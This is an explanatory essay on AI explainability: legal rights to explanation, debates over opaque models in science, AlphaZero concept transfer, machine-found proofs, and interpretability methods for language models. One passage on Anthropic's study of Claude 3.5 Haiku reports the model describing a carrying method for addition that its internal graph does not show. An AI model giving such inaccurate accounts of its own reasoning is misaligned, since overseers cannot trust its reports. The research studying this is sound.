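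People can't easily avoid employers, schools, courts and lenders, which have a great deal of power over them. People need to understand these institutions' rules in advance so that they can plan. Someone who knows that lenders count late payments, for example, can take care to pay on time. After a decision, people need to find out whether the institution made a mistake, broke its own rules or applied an unfair one. Vredenburgh therefore wants explanations to cover both the rules that led to a decision and the reasons meant to justify those rules.

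The argument for giving people an explanation doesn't depend on how accurate the system is. If a lender judges 95% of applicants correctly, the other 5% still need something specific to dispute. The explanation doesn't have to cover every step in the calculation, since few applicants could use that.

In *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply by distinguishing several meanings of such a right and arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, it does not exist. Their position is most persuasive where something else would protect the same interest better. For example, an applicant who suspects racial discrimination learns little from the reasons for her own refusal, while an auditor can learn much more by comparing thousands of decisions. The rule lists for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones,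 even though the lists were completely transparent.

A right to explanation may also have drawbacks. If it forces an institution to use a less accurate model, more people will receive wrong decisions, and some of them might have preferred the more accurate model. An explanation that sounds reasonable could also persuade people to accept a decision they ought to challenge, just as explanations persuade users to accept wrong advice.

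People still need individual reasons even when there are audits and appeals. Suppose a lender refuses someone because its records show a debt she has already paid. An audit of thousands of decisions probably won't find that error. She could correct it in a day, but only if she knows the debt was the reason. The case for a right to an explanation is therefore strongest for facts about themselves that people can check or change, and much weaker for a full account of how the model works.

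### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring an account of how a system works. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without real human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

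The same court explained what "meaningful information" means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it, and a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

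The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company can work this out for a black box by changing one input and running the model again. For example, it could tell an applicant that the model would have accepted her if she had owed €2,000 less. That statement is true of the model and easy to check, even if nobody can explain what the model learned. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

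Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on an AI system's output can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation doesn't have to explain how the model calculated its output. The right applies even when a person makes the decision, and it covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

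Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the right depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on those systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in this list. Postponing the definition could leave Article 86 formally in force with little to apply to.

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to the specific main reasons. A lender can't simply report that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders that this requirement applies however complex their algorithms are.

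These reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. If a score adds up points for separate factors, the commentary also allows the lender to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. A neural network doesn't award separate points, so a lender that uses one needs a post hoc method to pick the main reasons, and two methods may pick different ones.

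| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | Does it require an account of the model's working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after case C-203/22 | Automated decisions with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Partly, in plain terms and without the full calculation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Serious adverse decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
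| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit | The specific main reasons | No |

None of these rules bans black boxes, but a lender that gives false reasons can be liable under any of them. The lender therefore needs a way to check that the reasons it gives are the ones that affected the model's output. Even accurate reasons describe only the model the lender chose. Another model from the same Rashomon set might have refused the same applicant for a different reason, or accepted her.

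### What people prefer when they can't have both

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants consistently preferred AI whose decisions people could understand, and they thought this mattered most when the stakes were high or the system was sharing out something scarce. But when they had to choose between an understandable system and a more accurate one in those situations, they prioritized accuracy.

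These answers support the trade-off in Hinton's surgeon example. They also depend on its main assumption, because participants who choose the more accurate system take its accuracy as given.

People may also answer differently when they have time to consider particular uses. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members, that met for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy for two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. One of their reasons, close to Vredenburgh's argument, was that an explanation gives people a chance to learn from a decision and improve their prospects next time.

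## Can science rest on models that predict but do not explain?

A patient or a lender may accept a system that nobody can explain if it gives better results. Scientists have a further reason to object, because one purpose of science is to explain the world. Yet they increasingly use neural networks whose workings they can't describe. Philosophers disagree about whether a network that nobody understands can help people understand the world.

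### Sullivan's defence of opaque models

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that science can rest on models that predict but do not explain. In her view, the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent in the world.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's simple 1971 model, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, although each coin needs only 30% of its neighbours to be of the same kind.

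Schelling's model, which moved coins around a board, showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, but not that any real city became segregated that way. Showing that required evidence that people move house because of such preferences, and researchers found some about twenty years later. Knowing more about the model's implementation would not have helped, because it makes no difference whether the coins are on a board or in a computer, or which coin moves first.

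Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of them. It was about 15% more accurate than the alternatives, but did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is little help in identifying who has it. If so, the network's predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and nobody can yet use it to explain why people fall ill.

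The second network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Her third example is a network built to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features it used were grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones.

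The three networks are equally opaque but differ greatly in how much they help people understand. Sullivan concludes that opacity does not explain the difference.

### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that evidence linking a model to the world matters, but deny that it makes the model's opacity harmless. The comparison of three networks can't show that such evidence makes opacity harmless, because all three were opaque. A test of opacity's effect would have to compare models that have equally good evidence behind them but differ in whether people understand them.

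Räz and Beisbart also reject an analogy in Sullivan's argument. She points out that a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, without knowing how the programmer wrote it. They reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is and can work out the right answer for any number. Nobody has a comparable definition of the function computed by a network that reads handwritten digits. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible inputs, and people have checked the right answer for only a few tens of thousands.

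Sullivan thinks saliency maps and similar tests reveal enough about how a network works in general. Räz and Beisbart object that each map describes the network's behaviour near one input and may be unreliable even there, as the tests by Adebayo and colleagues showed.

Räz and Beisbart's main objection to Sullivan is about the word "understanding". A network can predict accurately, suggest possible causes, or point researchers towards a pattern worth investigating. If any of these counts as understanding, Sullivan is right, but her claim is modest. If understanding means having an approximately correct explanation of why something happens, they think opacity hinders it. A network may predict well by using a pattern that has nothing to do with the cause, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Someone who doesn't know which patterns the network uses can't tell whether those patterns explain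 the result.

Schelling's model supports them here more than it supports Sullivan. Researchers had to know the model's rule, that people move because of their neighbours, before they could look for evidence that real people follow it. With Deep Patient, nobody knows which rule to test. Researchers can therefore remove some link uncertainty only by finding out how the model works, so the two obstacles are less separate than Sullivan's argument requires.

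### AlphaFold as a test

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its predictions usually agree closely with shapes measured in the laboratory. Whether it helps biologists understand proteins depends on what they are asking.

Suppose a biologist wants to know why a mutation disables an enzyme. AlphaFold predicts the enzyme's shape, and she sees that the mutation lies in the pocket where the enzyme binds its target. The explanation comes from chemistry she already understands. She needs good evidence that the shape is right, but doesn't need to know how the network arrived at it. Sullivan's view works well in cases like this.

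She might instead ask why the chain folds into that shape. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) quotes the structural biologists Perrakis and Sixma, who point out that AlphaFold has learned the results of folding rather than the physical process. It correctly predicts the fold of a single chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. In nature that fold would never exist without heme, a chemical group containing iron, which is not part of the amino-acid sequence. The network therefore can't have reached its prediction by following what happens in a cell. More evidence that AlphaFold's shapes are accurate would not help answer her question, and here Räz and Beisbart have the stronger argument.

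Leaving the physical process out of a model also affects how far scientists can trust its predictions. Buijsman and Durán quote researchers who attribute AlphaFold's success to an essentially complete library of the basic shapes that proteins take. With such a library, a new protein will usually resemble something in the training data. Climate scientists lack this advantage. In 2018 Rasp and colleagues trained a network to imitate a detailed physical simulation that was too slow for long-term forecasts. The network was accurate on its test data but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in training. The philosopher Kawamleh, whose analysis Buijsman and Durán discuss, attributes the failure to the network's lack of any representation of convection, the rising of warm air.

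Cox made this same objection to Breiman, and it is especially serious for climate models because people use them to make predictions about conditions that have not occurred before.

Neuroscience is an exception to much of this, because the network itself can serve as a model of the brain. Buijsman and Durán think artificial neurons may represent real ones in a simplified way, and networks may help explain how brains form general categories from experience. They also urge caution, since changing a few pixels in a picture of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, a mistake no person would make.

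### Is prediction replacing inference?

Breiman complained in 2001 that nearly all statisticians preferred models they could interpret. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) studied what has happened since, across all the sciences, in *From inference to prediction*. They searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques and found 4,945,090 publications that mentioned at least one. They labelled each technique as inference or prediction, according to its usual purpose. Linear and logistic regression count as inference because researchers use the weights to learn how one variable depends on another. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees count as prediction.

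Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in the physical, life, health and social sciences. Linear and logistic regression have grown at about the same rate as the literature or more slowly, and they have lost ground in health and social science, where researchers traditionally expected to be able to interpret their models.

Méndez Isla and colleagues describe two waves in researchers' use of deep networks. From 2015 to 2021, researchers mostly trained networks on their own data, so they could report what they had done and others could in principle repeat it. After 2022, the fastest growth was in the use of large language models such as ChatGPT. A researcher who uses one of these through a company's website controls only the prompt. The company chooses the training data and may change the model at any time, so commercial secrecy adds to the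 technical difficulty of understanding the network.

The figures show that prediction has spread, but not that scientists have given up explaining. A technique can lose share while more people use it. If machine learning papers double from 1,000 to 2,000 and those using regression rise from 400 to 600, regression's share falls from 40% to 30% even though its use has grown by half. Over the whole period, logistic regression was the most common technique, appearing in 11% of the papers, compared with 4% for deep learning.

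Counting which techniques studies use also doesn't show what the studies were for. A doctor may use logistic regression only to predict who will die, while a biologist may use a deep network to count cells and then run an ordinary experiment to learn what makes them multiply. And researchers seldom mention routine methods in an abstract. Only about 3% of medical publications mentioned any of the 255 techniques, which seems low for a list that includes linear and logistic regression.

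Chomsky complained about science that merely approximates data. To find out whether his complaint now applies outside linguistics, someone would have to read a sample of the papers Méndez Isla and colleagues identified and record which ones use a prediction in place of an explanation.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A network that predicts without explaining might still contain something people could learn. Chess is a good place to look because programs have long played better than any human, and their play can be compared with centuries of written human knowledge. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

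Much of what AlphaZero learned was familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Other work suggests strong play also involves less familiar ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may have discarded information that no longer matters for choosing a move.

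In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have, and to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions or players of similar rank.

1. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one sequence of moves to another, and left out near ties.
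2. For each concept they looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the neurons in one layer, that separated the preferred sequence from the rejected one.
3. They kept only teachable concepts. They showed example positions to another AI system that did not know the concept, and checked whether it then played similar positions better.
4. They kept only novel concepts, by checking whether the vector contained information found in the network's activity during AlphaZero's games but not during human ones.
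5. They found positions in which each remaining concept determined the best moves, and turned these into puzzles.

The second step is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ lists the activity of the neurons after move t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ does the same for the rejected one. The product v·z is the sum of each neuron's activity times its weight, and it measures how strongly the concept is present. The preferred sequence must score higher after every move. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the two scores must differ by some margin. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and making it small favours concepts that involve few neurons.

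Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activities of (2, 5, 1) in the preferred sequence and (2, 1, 3) in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) separates them, with scores of 5 and 1, but so does (0, 0, −1), with scores of −1 and −3. One comparison isn't enough to tell which vector describes the idea behind the move, so Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred sequence with rejected ones that branched off later. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something rather than seeking it, they looked for a vector that gave the preferred sequence the lower score.

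To test for novelty, researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions and compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games produced activity that varied in more independent directions than the grandmasters' games did, so the researchers searched those layers for new concepts.

In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

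The four grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set. According to the first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points.

That is a remarkable result for players who had little left to learn from other people. But there were only four players and no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much they learned about particular concepts and how much they just got used to AlphaZero's style. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players won more games.

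It is less clear whether the grandmasters received an explanation they could pass on. Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them, and describe the concept in the example only as manoeuvres that span the board. The players' comments suggested that they understood the plans, but a player who has absorbed an idea from examples may not be able to state it. She could still share the puzzles for another player to study and check against a chess program, which would convey more than a prediction but less than a principle.

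### From a trained network to a formula

Physicists usually hope to find a formula. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos and colleagues (2022) extracted one from a neural network that had learned to simulate the solar system. They trained the network on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and larger moons, without giving it any of their masses.

They used a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a connection. For every pair, a small neural network called the edge function calculates a force. The model adds up the forces on each body and divides by the body's mass to get its acceleration:

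aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ

Training adjusts the edge function and the masses together until the predicted movements match the observed ones. At this stage the model can predict orbits, but its account of gravity is a set of neural network parameters.

The second stage is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which introduced the approach, describes a program that combines variables, constants and operations such as multiplication at random, and keeps searching for the combination that fits best. Lemos and colleagues applied such a search to the forces calculated by the edge function. The formula they found was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation:

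F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Training the network first made the search much easier. A formula for the movements of the whole solar system would be enormously complicated, but the force between two bodies depends on only a few quantities.

Norvig's handshake example showed what such a formula adds. Anyone can use Newton's law to work out that doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by four, and can apply it to a comet that was not in the data. Scientists can also discover where the law fails. In the nineteenth century, astronomers calculated that it did not quite account for Mercury's orbit. They could not have found this discrepancy, which Einstein later explained, from an accurate table of Mercury's positions alone.

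Lemos and colleagues present their result as a test of the method, since the answer was already known. They also gave the model a good deal of physics by assuming Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, and his third, which makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They assumed too that the force law is the same everywhere and in every direction. The formula was easy to extract partly because the network had a separate component for the force between two bodies. Without that component, a researcher would not know which numbers to fit.

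A subject may also have no short law to find. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a study in which researchers trained a classifier on simulated star clusters to predict which might contain a medium-sized black hole, then extracted rules that explain its choices. Astronomers can use such rules to decide where to point a telescope, but the rules don't explain how the black hole formed.

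Newton's law of gravitation describes how strongly masses attract each other but not why they do, and Newton admitted that he could not explain it. Physicists still counted the law as a great advance in understanding because it covered falling apples, tides and planets with one short rule. A formula extracted from a network could be just as valuable even if nobody knew why it held.

### Solutions that physicists can't understand

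Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, worries that some results may not reduce to anything simple. He expects that in the near future computers will produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because he thinks physicists should aim to understand everything from first principles. His remarks come from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

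Krenn thinks researchers could develop tools, perhaps using AI, that break such solutions into pieces small enough to follow. Such tools would be enough to make a long argument understandable if every part of it makes sense. They would help less with a learned solution in which thousands of small effects matter only in combination, because a person could understand each effect and still not see why the whole solution works.

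Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, aims to transfer at least some of a network's knowledge to people. She borrows an idea from education, the "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. On this view, concepts just beyond what experts know are worth teaching before those far beyond it. But Newsroom America reports doubts about whether the method would work outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

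A more radical reply is that Krenn expects too much of science. Buijsman and Durán quote the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thinks people must now evaluate the world through computational methods "that transcend our own abilities". LeCun seems to take a similar view when he recommends networks that predict turbulence without explaining it.

This is sensible advice for an engineer who needs to know how air will flow over a wing. As a general policy for physics, it has a practical drawback as well as an intellectual one. The climate network failed in warmer conditions because it lacked the physics of rising air, and scientists could diagnose the failure because they already knew that physics from elsewhere. In a field with only predictive networks, scientists would have no independent knowledge to check the networks against.

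### Proofs found by machines

In physics and medicine, people want an explanation both to know whether to trust a result and to understand it. Mathematicians can separate these two aims. A proof checker, a program such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and however they found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

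On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of them came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians had to check the others by reading them. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company had found a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

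One of the checked proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Researchers later proved that if Khot's conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

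The proof removed that "if." Anyone could immediately rely on the result without reading the proof or knowing anything about the model. Distribution shift isn't a risk either, because a theorem stays true when conditions change. Hinton's argument for the surgeon who can't explain himself applies here without the doubts about unfamiliar patients.

Mathematicians still wanted to know how the proof works. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof checker can confirm that a construction works, but only someone who knows the field can recognise that it is new. Knowing that the conjecture is true lets mathematicians use that result, but if they also understand the construction, they may be able to use it on other problems.

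People missed this kind of understanding long before AI could find proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that the resulting controversy reflected a desire for a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. A formal check completed about ten years later removed the remaining doubt but did not make the proof more enlightening.

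Human proofs can also be too long for anyone to understand in full. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had produced a version that a computer could check. The agents found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Most mathematicians who used the classification had relied on the word of a few specialists, so the agents' work gave them better grounds for believing it.

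A mathematician can understand a proof by studying its lines, without knowing anything about the network that found it, just as she can follow a colleague's argument without knowing what happened in the colleague's brain. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the addition network reached its answers, but the trigonometry it used was already in school textbooks.

Even a mathematician who mastered all 722 manuscripts would therefore know little about the model's learned solution. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The proofs show why those theorems are true, but not why the model succeeded on those problems and not on the others, or which problems it will be able to solve next.

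## How much of a large language model can now be explained?

Demanding an explanation of a learned solution is reasonable only if somebody can produce one. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network with 512 neurons performs a task from school mathematics. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized language model, has about 1.3 million neurons, and nobody knows in advance which procedures to look for in it. Researchers disagree sharply about how much progress they have made in explaining such models, partly because they count different things.

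### Neurons and features

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Between these layers are blocks called MLPs, which contain the neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. The output is called its activation. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 3 and −4, and the rule turns negative totals into zero. The total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. If both inputs are 1, the total is −1 and the activation is 0.

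To explain a model's behaviour, researchers need to know what a neuron's activation stands for as well as how the neuron calculated it. Working out what it stands for is difficult because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron in a very small Gemma model that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

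Many researchers therefore stopped studying single neurons and looked for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how the AI company Anthropic found such features in its Claude models and boosted one that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

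### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Two neurons can represent three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Colorado | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that concept's row and adds the results. If a text is about cars, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The score for cars is then 1, while cats and Colorado both score −0.5. The network can ignore negative scores, so it gets the right answer.

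If the text is about both cats and cars, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Cats and cars each score 0.5, so the network still detects both, but more weakly. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel out and the network can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore works only when few of the possible concepts appear at once, as in most texts. A network with thousands of neurons can hold an enormous number of patterns that barely interfere with one another.

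If language models store concepts this way, studying one neuron at a time won't reveal them. Neuron 1 in the table, for example, is involved in all three concepts and isn't specific to any of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations x from one place in the model and converts them into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training minimises

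‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into the list (0, 1, 0), meaning "cars and nothing else". Nobody tells it what the features are. Researchers work that out afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate each one.

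An autoencoder is only an approximation and may leave out something important. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that a researcher who reads neurons directly doesn't rely on a second trained model, and can remove the neurons to test what they do.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much these approximations lost. When researchers replaced the activations at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's rebuilt version, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are much harder to achieve. Neel Nanda, the lead author of the modular addition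 study, replied that it was difficult to convert loss into computing power, and that researchers didn't know how to judge an autoencoder's quality. He still guessed that autoencoders could be useful.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known explanations of this kind are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, using a transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder imitates what an MLP does to its input, instead of just rebuilding a set of activations. The researchers used it to graph which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

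For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running side by side.

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. One path combines the approximate sizes and concludes that the answer is somewhere near 92.
3. The other path has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It works like an entry in a memorised table and gives an answer that ends in 5.
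4. The model combines the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path would be enough alone. The rough path can't tell 95 from 94, and the last-digit path can't tell 95 from 85.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. So researchers can't rely on a model's description of its method, even when the answer is right and the described method would produce it.

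Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so the figure can't be generalized to everything people ask Claude to do. They also say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. One reason is that the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show how the model used a word it attended to, but not why it attended to that word.

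### Was superposition a mistake?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons too soon, though he describes the essay as a working hypothesis. He had helped to create the view he disputed. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and several colleagues published some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, from an image network called InceptionV1. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another example, the network seemed to spread its representation of a car across several neurons for dogs.

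Cammarata now thinks they misread both. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports his new explanation that the first neuron responded to a V shape shared by cats' faces and cars. In the second case, superposition requires some later part of the network to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata found that nothing did. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of the right kind.

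Cammarata also retrained the network. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to people. He kept the size and training data the same but made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, of the kind engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret.

The most telling experiment compared networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, neurons in the smaller ones should mix more unrelated concepts. Cammarata found that they covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds. This is good evidence against superposition in these image networks, but it doesn't settle whether language models use it, since they have to store far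 more facts.

For language models, Cammarata contrasts old and new figures. In 2023 a project that he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave very different results:

| Share of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Cammarata's judgement |
|---|---|
| Roughly 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
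| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

A neuron in this type of model can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He counts these two "poles" separately because each may have its own meaning.

The two percentages measure different things. The OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron in the much older GPT-2, then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main function can still fail that test if the description is poor. Cammarata attributes the change to both better tools and newer models. He warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

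Whether a neuron is a mixture depends on what counts as one thing. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But people can connect almost any two ideas through a chain of small steps, so a generous judge could explain away nearly every mixture this way. The explanation is more convincing when researchers have watched the offshoots appear during training, as Cammarata says he has.

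### What other researchers found in neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), they found that a language model's neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, and they used the neurons to trace how models reach their outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features found by transcoders are "neurons in disguise". For a typical feature of this kind, a single neuron's activation predicted when the feature would be active with an AUC of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect. Some of the work that went into finding such features may therefore have rediscovered individual neurons.

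Researchers usually label a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of a Gospel (the Gospel of John). In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

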